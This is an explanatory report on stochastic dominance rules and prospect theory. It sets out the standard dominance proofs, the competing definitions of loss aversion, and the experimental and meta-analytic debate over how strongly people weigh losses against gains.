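# Loss Aversion and Stochastic Dominance: From Prospect Theory to Dominance Rules for Gains and Losses

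## Gambles, expected utility and the standard dominance rules

Stochastic dominance is a family of rules for ranking gambles without knowing a person's exact preferences. Each rule covers a class of people, such as everyone who prefers more money to less, and ranks gamble A above gamble B only if every member of that class would agree. In the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, Levy (1992) dates the first uses of the idea to 1932. Economists worked out the standard rules around 1970, and these were then applied in finance, agriculture, marketing and operations research.

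Those rules rest on assumptions about what people care about. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, which replaced those assumptions. In prospect theory, people respond to gains and losses from a reference point (often what they have now), mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, and distort probabilities. Some of the standard rules fail for such people, and researchers have since built others. This report covers the standard rules first because the later ones copy their design.

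### Prospects and expected utility

A prospect, or gamble, is a list of possible outcomes, here amounts of money, with their probabilities. Its distribution function F(x) is the probability that the outcome is x or less. For a fair coin toss that pays $10 on tails and $30 on heads, F is 0 below $10, ½ from $10 to just under $30, and 1 from $30 up. A low curve is good because it means that poor outcomes are unlikely.

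Expected utility is the usual theory of how people value prospects. A utility function u turns each amount of money into a level of satisfaction, and a prospect is worth the average of those levels, weighted by probability. The coin toss is worth ½u(10) + ½u(30). According to *Expected Utility Hypothesis* (Machina, 2008), the mathematicians Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli each proposed this theory to deal with a game that pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼, $4 with probability ⅛, and so on without end. Each possible payoff adds 50 cents to the average, so the average is infinite, but no sensible person would pay a large sum to play. If satisfaction grows like the square root or the logarithm of wealth, the game is worth only a moderate amount.

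Expected utility theory won general acceptance after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from axioms in 1944. Machina explains that most of its empirical content comes from the independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a mixture of A and a third prospect to a mixture of B and the same prospect at the same odds. This is why probabilities enter the formula as plain weights, with a probability of 0.02 counting exactly twice as much as a probability of 0.01.

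In expected utility theory, the shape of u describes a person's attitude to risk, and risk aversion means that u is concave. A concave function never gets steeper, so each extra dollar adds no more satisfaction than the last. Suppose u is the square root of the payoff, and the prospect is an even chance of $0 or $100. Its expected utility is 5, which is also the utility of a sure $25. This person would therefore take any sure amount above $25 over the prospect, even though its average payoff is $50.

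### First-order dominance

Prospect A first-order dominates prospect B when A's distribution function is nowhere above B's. Equivalently, A first-order dominates B when everyone with a non-decreasing utility function likes A at least as much as B.

A small case shows the first version at work. A is the coin toss above, $10 or $30 at even odds. B pays nothing with probability ¼, $10 with probability ½, and $30 with probability ¼. Between $0 and $10 the curves stand at 0 for A and ¼ for B. Between $10 and $30 they stand at ½ and ¾. A's curve is never the higher one, so A dominates. The utilities agree, since A's expected utility exceeds B's by ¼[u(30) − u(0)], which is negative for nobody who prefers more to less. (Dominance compares odds and makes no promise about a single draw. If two people play A and B separately, the one holding B may well walk off with $30 while the other gets $10.)

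Why do the two versions always match? Princeton University's *Stochastic Dominance* (2007), a set of lecture notes, gets there with one integration by parts. Let F be the distribution function of A and G that of B, with all outcomes between a and b, and let f be A's density. Then

E[u(A)] = ∫ u(x) f(x) dx = u(b) − ∫ u′(x) F(x) dx.

The same holds for B with G in place of F. Subtracting one from the other removes u(b) and leaves

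E[u(A)] − E[u(B)] = ∫ u′(x) [G(x) − F(x)] dx.

The difference in expected utility is therefore the gap between the two curves, weighted by the slope of u at each outcome and added up over all outcomes. If u never falls, the weights are never negative. If F also never exceeds G, the gaps are never negative, so A is at least as good.

The curve test is also no stricter than it needs to be. Suppose F rises above G at some amount x*. Lecture notes from MIT consider a person who gets utility 1 from anything above x* and 0 from anything else. That person's expected utility is the chance of ending above x*, which is 1 − F(x*) for A and the larger number 1 − G(x*) for B. This person prefers B, so the preference for A can be unanimous only if F never rises above G.

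### Second-order dominance

The distribution functions of most interesting pairs of gambles cross. Second-order dominance can rank some of these pairs because it requires agreement only among people who prefer more and dislike risk, meaning those with non-decreasing, concave utility functions. A second-order dominates B when, for every x, the area under A's distribution function from the lowest outcome up to x is no larger than the area under B's. A's curve may rise above B's at higher outcomes, provided the area by which it lies below B's at lower outcomes is large enough to offset this.

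Let C pay $10 or $20 at even odds, and let D pay $0 or $28 at even odds. First-order dominance cannot rank them, because D has both the lowest and the highest payoff. Second-order dominance compares the areas under their cumulative distribution functions. Up to $10 the areas are 0 for C and 5 for D, up to $20 they are 5 and 10, and up to $28 they are 13 and 14. The areas change linearly between these points, so C's area is never larger than D's. C therefore dominates D by the second-order rule, and every risk averter should choose it. Someone who likes risk may prefer D. If u(x) = x², for example, expected utility is 250 for C and 392 for D.

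The proof needs a second integration by parts. Write S_A(x) and S_B(x) for the two areas up to x. The Princeton University notes arrive at

E[u(A)] − E[u(B)] = u′(b) [S_B(b) − S_A(b)] + ∫ u″(x) [S_A(x) − S_B(x)] dx.

The total area S(b) equals b minus the prospect's mean, so the first bracket is A's mean minus B's. If u is non-decreasing and concave, u′ is never negative and u″ is never positive, so both terms are zero or more when S_A never exceeds S_B. For the converse, suppose a person values every dollar equally up to any chosen amount k and has no use for money beyond it. This person's utility function is concave and its expected value is k − S(k), so they prefer B if A has the larger area at k. S(k) is also the average amount by which the prospect falls short of k, counting zero when it does not fall short. A therefore second-order dominates B when A's average shortfall is no larger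 than B's for every k.

Three pairs of economists share the credit. Hadar and Russell (1969), in *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects*, and Hanoch and Levy in the same year published the rules, and Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, came to the second one from a different question. They wanted to know when one random amount is riskier than another with the same mean. Their paper took up four candidate answers:

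- the riskier prospect equals the other plus noise that averages zero;
- every risk averter prefers the other;
- the riskier prospect has more weight in its tails;
- the riskier prospect has the larger variance.

The first three turn out to be the same ordering. Variance is the odd one out. (Their version insists on equal means because it asks for agreement among all concave functions, including decreasing ones. Dropping the people who dislike money lets the rule compare prospects with different means, as with C and D.)

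Variance, which much of finance uses as the measure of risk, does not always predict which of two gambles with the same mean a risk-averse person will prefer. In an example from the Princeton University notes, one lottery pays 0, 2, 4 or 6 with equal chances and another pays 0.1, 3 or 5.9 with equal chances. Both average 3, but the first has a variance of 5.000 and the second 5.607. A person whose utility rises by 2 for each dollar up to 3 and by 1 for each dollar after that is risk-averse, yet prefers the second lottery, because its expected utility is 5.033 and the first's is 5.000. Neither lottery second-order dominates the other.

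### What a smaller class buys

The rules sometimes fail to rank two prospects even when the choice looks obvious. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, compare a sure dollar with a gamble that pays a million dollars with probability 0.99 and nothing with probability 0.01. Neither rule ranks the pair. Between $0 and $1, the gamble's cumulative probability is 0.01 and the sure dollar's is zero, so the gamble cannot dominate under either rule. The sure dollar cannot dominate the gamble either. The rules again have to allow for a person who has no use for money beyond some point. If that point is $1, the person's expected utility is 0.99 from the gamble and 1 from the sure dollar.

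Leshno and Levy doubt that such a person exists, so they exclude the most extreme utility functions from the class. A dominance rule ranks one gamble above another only if no utility function in the class reverses the order, so a smaller class allows the rule to rank more pairs. Second-order dominance, for example, ranks every pair that first-order dominance ranks, as well as some that it doesn't. But the ranking need not hold for people whose utility functions are excluded, such as the risk lover who preferred D. A class with only one utility function ranks every pair, but only for a person with that function. How far to narrow the class is a matter of judgement. Leshno and Levy concede that the size of the violation to allow is subjective, and suggest finding it by experiment.

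The rule leaves some pairs of prospects unranked because risk averters disagree about them. Suppose two prospects have equal means, and the area under the cumulative distribution function up to a given outcome is larger for one prospect at some outcomes and larger for the other elsewhere. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that there is then always one risk averter who prefers the first prospect and another who prefers the second.

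This also makes a finding of dominance useful to someone who has to choose on behalf of others. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) studies a planner who decides which people should receive a treatment and gives extra weight to bad results. There are many formulas for that extra weight. If the welfare distribution under one policy second-order dominates the distribution under another, all the paper's formulas rank the two policies the same way. If neither dominates, the ranking depends on the formula, and the planner has to defend a particular trade-off between the worst-off and the average.

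A rule can also be derived without first choosing a class of utility functions. Mao, Wang and Zhao (2026) build fractional-degree rules, which lie between the standard orders, by asking which transformations of the prospects should leave a ranking unchanged. The rules for gains and losses mostly follow the older method of fixing the shape of the utility function and then finding the matching condition on the curves.

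### The assumption of final wealth

The outcomes in the Princeton University notes are amounts of wealth, which was the standard reading. Machina gives the example of a homeowner with wealth w who buys q dollars of earthquake insurance at a price of g per dollar of cover. The utility function applies to w − gq + q if the earthquake comes and to w − gq if it does not, so present wealth matters only as part of the total.

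A person with $10,000 who might win or lose $100 on a coin toss faces final wealth of $10,100 or $9,900. A person with $9,900 who might win $200 or nothing on the same toss faces the same two amounts. If both people have the same utility function, expected utility of final wealth assigns the two prospects the same value, even though only the first person can lose money.

Expected utility was usually combined with two further assumptions. The first is that a single utility function covers amounts above and below a person's present position, without treating that position as special. The second is that the function is concave throughout, so people are risk averse for both good and bad outcomes. Machina describes risk aversion as "widely (though not universally)" assumed. An early exception came in 1948, when Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage drew a utility curve with a convex middle section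 to account for people who buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

Both dominance rules give the same result for changes in wealth as for final wealth, because adding a person's present wealth to every outcome shifts both distribution functions by the same distance and leaves the gaps and areas between them unchanged. The rules also allow the utility function to have a kink. The function in the variance example is twice as steep below 3 as above it, and it is still concave.

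Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that the utility functions that always agree with their ordering are exactly the concave ones, so a person whose utility function is strictly convex over some range will disagree with the ordering about some pair of prospects. One such pair is a sure amount inside that range and a gamble with equal chances of paying slightly more or slightly less, by the same amount. This person prefers the gamble, although no risk averter does.

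## The reference point and the value function

### Two problems with the same final outcomes

If people cared only about final wealth, two choices that lead to the same possible fortunes would get the same answer. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, tested this with hypothetical questions to students and university faculty. In their Problem 11, 70 people imagined that they had just received 1,000 Israeli pounds on top of whatever they owned. They then chose between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing. In Problem 12, 68 other people imagined a bonus of 2,000 and chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. (The median family at the time took home about 3,000 pounds a month.)

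With the bonus included, the sure option in both problems leaves a person 1,500 richer, and the gamble leaves them 1,000 or 2,000 richer with equal probability. Yet 84% chose the sure option in Problem 11, while 69% chose the gamble in Problem 12.

No utility function of final wealth can produce both majorities, even with distorted probabilities, unless the two groups happened to have very different tastes. This is because both problems offer the same final wealth with the same probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people ignore the bonus, which both options share, and compare the remaining gains or losses. The lack of real money is a fair worry about the method, but it could explain the result only if imaginary stakes made people more cautious in one problem and bolder in the other.

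Prospect theory attaches value to changes from a reference point. Kahneman and Tversky compare this to touch, where the same object feels hot or cold depending on the temperature the hand has adapted to. The reference point is usually what a person has now, but it can also be what they expected to have, or what they had before a recent loss. Suppose someone has just lost 2,000 in a business venture and can now take a sure 1,000 or an even chance of 2,000 or nothing. If they have accepted the loss, they see both options as gains, but if they haven't, they see a choice between a sure loss of 1,000 and an even chance of losing 2,000 or breaking even. Kahneman and Tversky expect a person who hasn't accepted the loss to take more risk.

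Kahneman and Tversky thought that wealth still matters. Strictly, they say, a person's attitude to money is like a book in which each page shows the value function for one level of wealth. They use a single value function because it differs little over moderate changes in wealth. For example, most people, rich or not, value an even chance of winning 1,000 at between 300 and 400 for sure.

### The shape of the value function

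The value function v assigns a subjective value to each gain or loss, with v(0) = 0. Besides reference dependence, Kahneman and Tversky gave it diminishing sensitivity and a steeper slope for losses than for gains.

Diminishing sensitivity means that a given change matters less the further it is from the reference point. The difference between gaining 100 and gaining 200 seems larger than the difference between gaining 1,100 and gaining 1,200, and the same goes for losses. This makes v concave for gains and convex for losses, which gives it an S shape. One pair of problems tested this by offering a choice between a 25% chance of 6,000 and a prospect that gave a 25% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 2,000. When the amounts were gains, 82% of people chose the second option, but when they were losses, 70% chose the first. Each nonzero amount has the same 25% probability, so the weight people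 give that probability cancels out. The choices therefore imply that v(6,000) < v(4,000) + v(2,000) for gains and v(−6,000) > v(−4,000) + v(−2,000) for losses.

Because v is convex for losses, people with this value function will gamble to avoid a sure loss, so second-order dominance does not cover them. Kahneman and Tversky allowed that v can turn concave again among large losses, since a loss big enough to force someone to sell their house may hurt far more than a convex curve would imply.

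The steeper slope for losses comes from an observation about bets. Most people dislike an even chance of winning or losing x, and they dislike it more as x grows. Take two such bets, with stakes x > y ≥ 0. In the 1979 theory each half of an even bet carries the same decision weight, so the weight cancels and the preference for the smaller bet becomes

v(y) + v(−y) > v(x) + v(−x), or v(−y) − v(−x) > v(x) − v(y).

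Setting y = 0 gives v(x) < −v(−x), so a loss outweighs an equal gain. Dividing by x − y and letting y approach x gives v′(x) ≤ v′(−x), so the function is at least as steep at a loss of x as at a gain of x. (Kahneman and Tversky print a strict inequality here, but the limit guarantees only the weak one.)

None of the paper's numbered problems includes such a bet, so in 1979 the premise rested mostly on common experience. Harry Markowitz had made the same observation in 1952, when he also proposed measuring utility from a person's present position. Ghossoub (2012), in *Towards a Purely Behavioral Definition of Loss Aversion*, points out that people who weight the chance of a loss more heavily than an equal chance of a gain can dislike symmetric bets even when v treats gains and losses alike.

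### The 1992 formula

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the function an explicit form:

v(x) = x^a for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^b for losses.

The exponents a and b control how quickly sensitivity diminishes as gains and losses grow, and λ is the loss-aversion coefficient. This form suits people whose cash equivalent for a prospect doubles when all its outcomes double, which was roughly true in Tversky and Kahneman's data. They fitted the formula separately to each of 25 graduate students. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25, though later studies have often reported different values for λ.

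With these numbers a gain of $100 has a value of 57.5 and a loss of $100 has a value of −129.5. For $200 the values are 105.9 and −238.3, slightly less than double in size.

Someone with an even chance of winning or losing $100 has the same possible final wealth as someone $100 poorer with an even chance of winning $200 or nothing, so the expected utility of final wealth is the same for both. Without probability weighting, the 1992 formula gives the first prospect a value of −36 and the second a value of 53.

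The formula also reproduces the majorities in Problems 11 and 12. A sure gain of 500 is worth 237, against 218 for an even chance of 1,000. For losses, both numbers are multiplied by −2.25, which gives −534 for the sure loss and −491 for the gamble, so the gamble is better. This reversal comes entirely from the curvature, because the loss-aversion coefficient multiplies both losses equally.

### Five definitions of loss aversion

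"Losses weigh more than gains" can mean several things. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*, compared five definitions on the same data. They traced the value functions of 48 people, without assuming a formula, by finding the amounts that made each person indifferent between two options. The table gives each definition, whether the 1992 function with its median values satisfies it, and how many of the 48 people were loss-averse under it, allowing for some error in their answers.

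| Definition | Condition, for all positive x and y | 1992 function | Loss-averse people, of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −v(−x) > v(x) | Yes | 39 |
| Slope | v′(−x) ≥ v′(x) | Yes | 30 |
| Neilson's weak form | v(−x)/(−x) ≥ v(y)/y | No | 15 |
| Neilson's strong form | v′(−x) ≥ v′(y) | No | 13 |
| Kink | slope just below 0 exceeds slope just above 0 | Both slopes infinite | 35 |

The size definition dates from 1979. Peter Wakker and Tversky proposed the slope definition in 1993, and from here on "loss aversion" on its own means the slope definition. It is equivalent to a dislike of symmetric bets that never shrinks as the stakes rise. Let L(x) = −v(−x) − v(x) be the amount by which a loss of x outweighs a gain of x. An even chance of winning or losing x is worth −½L(x), and L has slope v′(−x) − v′(x). The dislike therefore never shrinks exactly when v is at least as steep at −x as at x for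 every x.

Neilson's two forms of loss aversion compare every loss with every gain, even when their sizes differ. The weak form requires the average value lost per dollar of any loss to be at least the average value gained per dollar of any gain. The strong form requires the value function to be at least as steep at every loss as at every gain. Bowman, Minehart and Rabin (1999) had used the strong form before Neilson (2002). The kink definition, from Köbberling and Wakker's *An Index of Loss Aversion* (2005), concerns only the reference point.

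Most of the implications follow from the fact that the value of a gain or loss is the total of all the slopes between it and zero:

- **Slope implies size.** If every loss-side slope is at least as large as the matching gain-side slope, then so is the total.
- **The strong form implies both the slope definition and the weak form.** Setting y = x gives the slope definition. And if every slope for losses is at least as large as every slope for gains, the same is true of the averages.
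- **The weak form implies size.** Again, set y = x.

These hold except for ties, because the size definition requires a loss to weigh strictly more than a gain of the same size. Each of the four also implies that v is at least as steep just below zero as just above it, provided both slopes are finite.

The converse implications do not hold. Suppose a person values each dollar gained at 1. Each dollar lost subtracts 3 for the first ten dollars, 0.5 for the next ten, and 3 after that. A $10 loss then subtracts 30 and a $20 loss subtracts 35, so every loss outweighs an equal gain, and the average subtracted per dollar lost never falls below 1.75. This person is loss-averse by the size definition and by Neilson's weak form. But an even chance of winning or losing $10 is worth −10, and the same bet with $20 is worth −7.5, so the person dislikes both bets but prefers the larger one, which the slope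 definition rules out.

The 1992 function has the opposite combination, satisfying the slope definition but failing Neilson's weak form. Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* that the weak form implies turning down fair bets with unequal stakes as well as symmetric ones. A bet that loses $10,000 with probability 1 in 10,001 and otherwise wins $1 has an average payoff of zero. Under the 1992 function, the gain has a value of 1 and the loss about −7,450, so the bet is worth about 0.25 and the person accepts it. This takes the probabilities at face value, and someone who overweights the tiny chance of losing may well refuse. The weak form fails because sensitivity diminishes so much that the ten-thousandth dollar lost matters less than the first dollar gained. Any value function whose slope approaches zero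 for large losses will fail Neilson's forms in the same way.

### What happens when the exponents differ

The 1992 medians happen to give gains and losses the same exponent. This matters more than it seems to, because the ratio of the slopes at −x and x is

v′(−x) / v′(x) = (λb/a) · x^(b−a).

When a = b, the ratio is λ at every stake, so the function is loss-averse whenever λ is at least 1. When the exponents differ, x^(b−a) takes every positive value as x runs from zero to infinity, so the ratio falls below 1 at some stakes, however large λ is. The function also fails the size definition, though at a different point, because −v(−x)/v(x) = λx^(b−a).

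If λ stays at 2.25 and the gain exponent at 0.88, but the loss exponent falls to 0.80, the slope definition no longer holds for stakes above about $7,700. The size definition holds until about $25,000. Between these amounts, a loss still outweighs an equal gain, but the dislike of symmetric bets shrinks as the stakes grow. If we swap the exponents, so that losses have 0.88 and gains have 0.80, the slope definition fails only for stakes below about a thousandth of a cent, which are too small to affect anyone's choices.

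Unequal exponents also make λ depend on the unit of money. The person with exponents of 0.88 and 0.80 has a λ of 2.25 if we count money in dollars, but 3.25 if we count it in cents.

Real people seem to have different exponents for gains and losses. Abdellaoui and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.39 between the two. When they forced the loss exponent to equal the gain exponent, they misclassified 17 of the 48 people under the slope definition.

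Köbberling and Wakker designed their index to avoid the dependence on units and to separate loss aversion from the curvature of v and the weighting of probabilities. The power form is poorly suited to this purpose because, with exponents below 1, its slope is infinite on both sides of zero, and when the exponents differ, the ratio of the slopes goes to zero or infinity as x shrinks. They proposed an exponential form instead, whose slopes at a gain and a loss of x are e^(−ax) and λe^(−bx), where a and b are now rates of decay. The ratio of these slopes at zero is λ. This form satisfies the slope definition at every stake if λ is at least 1 and the slope decays no faster for losses than for gains.

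A kink is hard to measure because the experimenter has to estimate slopes from very small stakes. One of the 48 people had a coefficient of 71 by the kink definition and 2.9 by the size definition. Abdellaoui and colleagues still see the appeal of a single number that does not depend on curvature. They consider Neilson's two forms too strict for empirical work and do not choose among the rest.

### Why the definition decides the dominance rule

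Each definition of loss aversion describes a different class of people, and so leads to a different dominance rule. If we again take probabilities at face value, everyone who is loss-averse by the slope definition likes an even bet of $10 at least as much as an even bet of $20, so a rule for that class can rank the two bets. A rule for the size definition cannot, because its class includes the person for whom each of the second ten dollars lost lowers value by only 0.5. Everyone who fits Neilson's weak form would rather turn down the bet that risks $10,000 to win $1, or is indifferent, whereas some people who fit the slope definition would take it and others would not.

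A rule for Neilson's strong form would rank more pairs than a rule for the slope definition, but it would apply to fewer people, 13 of the 48 in the experiment instead of 30.

The kink definition does not help in deriving a new dominance rule, whatever its merits as a measure of loss aversion. Bending any continuous, increasing value function within a cent of the reference point can give it the required kink while barely changing the value of any prospect. Anyone who strictly disagreed with a ranking before the bend therefore still disagrees after it, so a rule for everyone with a kink at zero would rank exactly the pairs that first-order dominance ranks.

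Loss aversion and the S shape are also separate assumptions. Ghossoub gives examples of loss-averse functions that are not S-shaped, such as one that is convex for gains and concave for losses. With v(x) = x² for gains and −1.25x² for losses, the slope at a loss is always 1.25 times the slope at an equal gain. A rule for all loss-averse value functions must therefore allow for people who become more sensitive as the stakes grow. The 1992 formula with λ = 0.5 is S-shaped but gives losses half the weight of gains, so a rule for all S-shaped value functions must allow for people who mind losses less than they enjoy gains.

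## The evidence that losses weigh more than gains

### Refused bets and unsold mugs

The simplest evidence for loss aversion is that many people turn down small bets that are fair or slightly favourable. A concave utility function for wealth also makes people reluctant to bet, so these refusals are evidence of loss aversion only if concavity can't explain them. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that it can't when the stakes are small. Ert and Erev (2013) give an example in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*. If someone refuses an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 because their utility function is concave, they must also refuse an even chance of winning a billion dollars or losing $100.

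The argument assumes that the person would refuse the small bet at any level of wealth. Refusing it means that the next $11 are worth no more than the last $10, so a dollar among the next $11 is worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as a dollar among the last $10. If we divide wealth into blocks of $11, with a boundary at the present level, each block is worth at most 10/11 as much as the block below it. If the first block above present wealth is worth 1, that block and all those above it are together worth at most 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11. The nine blocks just below present wealth, which make up a loss of $99, are worth at least 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁹ = 14.9. So no prize would make the person risk losing $100 at even odds.

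Hardly anyone is that cautious, so something other than the curvature of utility must explain the small refusals. Loss aversion can explain them, because people who value gains and losses in proportion to their size, but weigh losses a little more than 1.1 times as much as gains, refuse the small bet and still take the large one.

A second kind of evidence involves no risk. Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to half of a group of students, chosen at random, and let them sell to the other half. Because the assignment was random, about half the mugs should have changed hands. Far fewer did, because the median owner asked about twice as much as the median buyer would pay. The same students traded tokens with a fixed cash value about as often as expected, so they understood the market. People seemed to value a thing more once they owned it, a pattern Thaler had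 already named the endowment effect. The proposed explanation was loss aversion: an owner counts giving up the mug as a loss, while a buyer counts getting it as a gain.

Peter Fishburn and Gary Kochenberger (1979) collected 30 utility functions that five earlier studies had obtained from people in business, and fitted one curve above a target level and another below it. According to Kahneman and Tversky (1979), all but one of the functions were considerably steeper for losses than for gains. Most of the curves for gains were concave, and most of those for losses were convex. Only three people were risk averse for both gains and losses.

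In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman reported a median λ of 2.25. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, point out that the evidence for this figure was limited, because the 25 students made choices without real stakes and Tversky and Kahneman reported neither a mean nor any measure of how much the students differed. Researchers in finance have nonetheless used 2.25 in their simulations for decades.

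### From an indifference to a number

An experimenter can measure λ by finding a bet that a person is indifferent between taking and refusing. Suppose that bet is an even chance of losing $10 or winning $20. The $10 loss then weighs as much as the $20 gain, so λ is 2 if amounts count in proportion to their size.

The answer changes with the rest of the theory. Let the value function have the same exponent a for gains and losses, and let w⁺ and w⁻ be the decision weights that the person gives to an even chance of a gain and of a loss. Indifference then means that

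w⁺ · 20^a = λ · w⁻ · 10^a, so λ = (w⁺/w⁻) · 2^a.

With equal weights and the 1992 exponent of 0.88, λ is 1.84. The 1992 weights for an even chance, about 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses, lower λ to 1.7. Studies can therefore report λ as 2, 1.84 or 1.7 for the same answer.

Most experimenters use a choice list to estimate the indifference point. Each row offers a gamble with the same loss but a larger gain than the row above, and the estimate comes from the row where the person starts to accept the gamble.

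Measuring λ requires prospects that mix gains and losses, because λ cancels out when every outcome is a loss. Some famous results are therefore not evidence of loss aversion. In one problem, people choose between two programmes against a disease that threatens 600 lives. Most prefer to save 200 for sure when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but most gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, notes that people often cite this result as evidence of loss aversion, although the version about deaths contains no gain to compare with the losses.

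The largest replication of prospect theory also can't show whether λ is above 1, because none of the 1979 problems it repeated mixes gains and losses. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) ran those problems in 19 countries and 13 languages and broadly confirmed the original results. *Ranking Policies Under Loss Aversion and Inequality Aversion* (Kobus, Kurek and Parker, 2025) cites the replication as evidence for loss aversion. The results are good evidence for two other claims, that people respond to gains and losses and that they gamble to avoid sure losses.

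### The pooled estimates

Brown and colleagues collected every estimate of λ they could find from 1992 to 2017, a total of 607 from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. They gave more weight to precise estimates and allowed for the tendency of estimates from the same article to be similar. In the version published in 2024, they put the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. That range excludes both 1, which would mean that losses and gains weigh equally, and 2.25, Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate from 1992.

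About 94% of the raw estimates exceed 1. Their median is 1.69, but a few are very large, so the choice of average matters a great deal. In 85 cases the original researchers had estimated λ for each person and reported both the mean and the median. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, because a few people with a very large λ can pull up the mean of a whole sample.

The estimate of 1.955 may be somewhat high. Brown and colleagues found many large, imprecise estimates and few small, imprecise ones, as would happen if disappointing results went unpublished. They attributed most of this to the skew and to λ having a lower limit of zero. In unpublished papers λ was about 0.27 lower, or roughly 1.7, though the difference was not statistically significant. λ is also less tightly defined than the narrow interval implies. Of the 302 estimates that used a power function, only 190 forced gains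 and losses to have the same exponent, so in the other 112 the value of λ depends on the unit of money.

Others have pooled smaller sets of studies and found lower estimates of loss aversion. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) combined 109 estimates from research on how shoppers choose between brands, and obtained 1.49 or 1.73, depending on how much they allowed for differences between the studies. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, fitted one version of cumulative prospect theory to the original choices in 17 articles and obtained an average of 1.31.

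Walasek and colleagues had just 19 data sets, which varied widely, and they left out experiments that adapted the questions to earlier answers. But every λ in their average means the same thing. Brown and colleagues took each λ as the original study defined and estimated it, and the features of study design that they recorded explained only 14.4% of the variation between estimates. Almost any single value of λ from 1.3 to 2 is defensible.

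### Stakes, wording and the range of payoffs

All these averages take the existing experiments as they are. Several critics think that the experiments themselves produce much of the loss aversion.

In *Acceptable losses* (2019), Eldad Yechiam objects that the 1979 paper reported no experiments on loss aversion. Collins quotes this objection in *Kahneman and Tversky's "debatable" loss aversion assumption*. Yechiam also reads the early utility studies differently, as showing that very large losses weighed more than gains but smaller losses often did not. The objection about the 1979 paper is fair, but it does not undermine the hundreds of estimates made since 1992. The point about the size of losses is more serious because newer experiments support it.

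Ert and Erev began with a bet that offers an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500. When earlier researchers asked people whether they would play, 45% said yes. When Ert and Erev asked others to choose between the same bet and $0 with certainty, 78% took the bet.

Ert and Erev then ran a comparison with real money and 150 students. One group considered an even chance of winning or losing 1,000 agorot (10 shekels, or about $2.70). Only 32% agreed to play, but 49% of the same students took the bet when asked to choose between it and a sure zero. The other group saw the amounts in shekels, as 10 instead of 1,000, and about half took the bet under either wording. The gains and losses were identical in all four versions, so no value function for money can explain why fewer students accepted one of them.

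In further experiments, Ert and Erev found that loss aversion also became more likely with high stakes, in long sessions without feedback, and when the safe option gave the best chance of coming out ahead. On choice lists, people looked loss-averse when the fair bet was among the worst bets on the list, but not when it was in the middle. A person who is unsure where to start accepting bets and picks a row near the middle will therefore seem loss-averse on a typical list.

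Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart (2015) made a related argument about the range of payoffs. They suspected that people judge an amount by how it ranks among the amounts they have recently seen. If an experiment offers gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20, a $10 loss is larger than about half the losses, while a $10 gain is larger than only a quarter of the gains, so the loss would feel bigger. Walasek and Stewart found the usual loss aversion with these ranges, but it vanished when the two ranges were equal and reversed when the losses had the wider range.

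Quentin André and Bart de Langhe replied that the groups had faced different bets, and that λ no longer differed once they estimated it only from the bets that all the groups saw. Walasek, Stewart and Timothy Mullett agreed, but pointed out that the groups still accepted those shared bets at very different rates. They concluded that nobody can measure λ reliably by asking people to accept or reject bets, which also weakens some of the evidence for loss aversion.

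Kellen Mrkva, Eric Johnson, Simon Gächter and Andreas Herrmann gave the fullest defence of loss aversion in *Moderating Loss Aversion* (2020). They tested five samples with more than 17,000 people in total and found loss aversion in every one, even for small amounts. Its strength varied with people's knowledge and experience, but it remained the norm.

Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, repeated the tasks and obtained the same result with the original design. They then removed the features that treated losses and gains differently: the unequal ranges, the presentation of losses in increasing order, and the framing of refusal as the status quo. Five studies of this kind with 2,001 people showed no loss aversion for small amounts, according to FORRT's entry on *Moderating Loss Aversion* in its database of replications. For stakes of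 a few dollars, the critics have the stronger case. Their experiments do not show whether people are loss-averse about sums that matter to them, which few researchers can afford to put at risk.

### Inertia and borrowed money

David Gal and Derek Rucker (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, attribute both the refused bets and the unsold mugs to inertia. They argue that people leave things as they are unless they have a reason to act. Collins describes an experiment in which Gal and Rucker gave people either a pen or a chocolate bar. When people were simply offered an exchange, they tended to keep what they had, as in the mug experiments. When everyone had to name the item they wanted, about the same proportion chose the pen whichever item they had started with.

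A defender of loss aversion can say that having to choose shifted people's reference point, so they no longer saw the item as theirs. Collins mentions this reply but finds such after-the-fact changes of reference point one of the least satisfying parts of prospect theory. He is also unconvinced by some of Gal and Rucker's other experiments, in which nobody really owned or lost anything.

In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) found that most of the people they surveyed showed an endowment effect, but its strength had no correlation with their loss aversion in bets. One trait therefore seems unlikely to explain both, so the mug experiments are weak evidence for a λ above 1 in choices about money. The study's bets are stronger evidence because people always chose between a mixed bet and a sure $0, a format in which inertia should have no effect, and 68%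 of the students in the main comparison still had a λ above 1.

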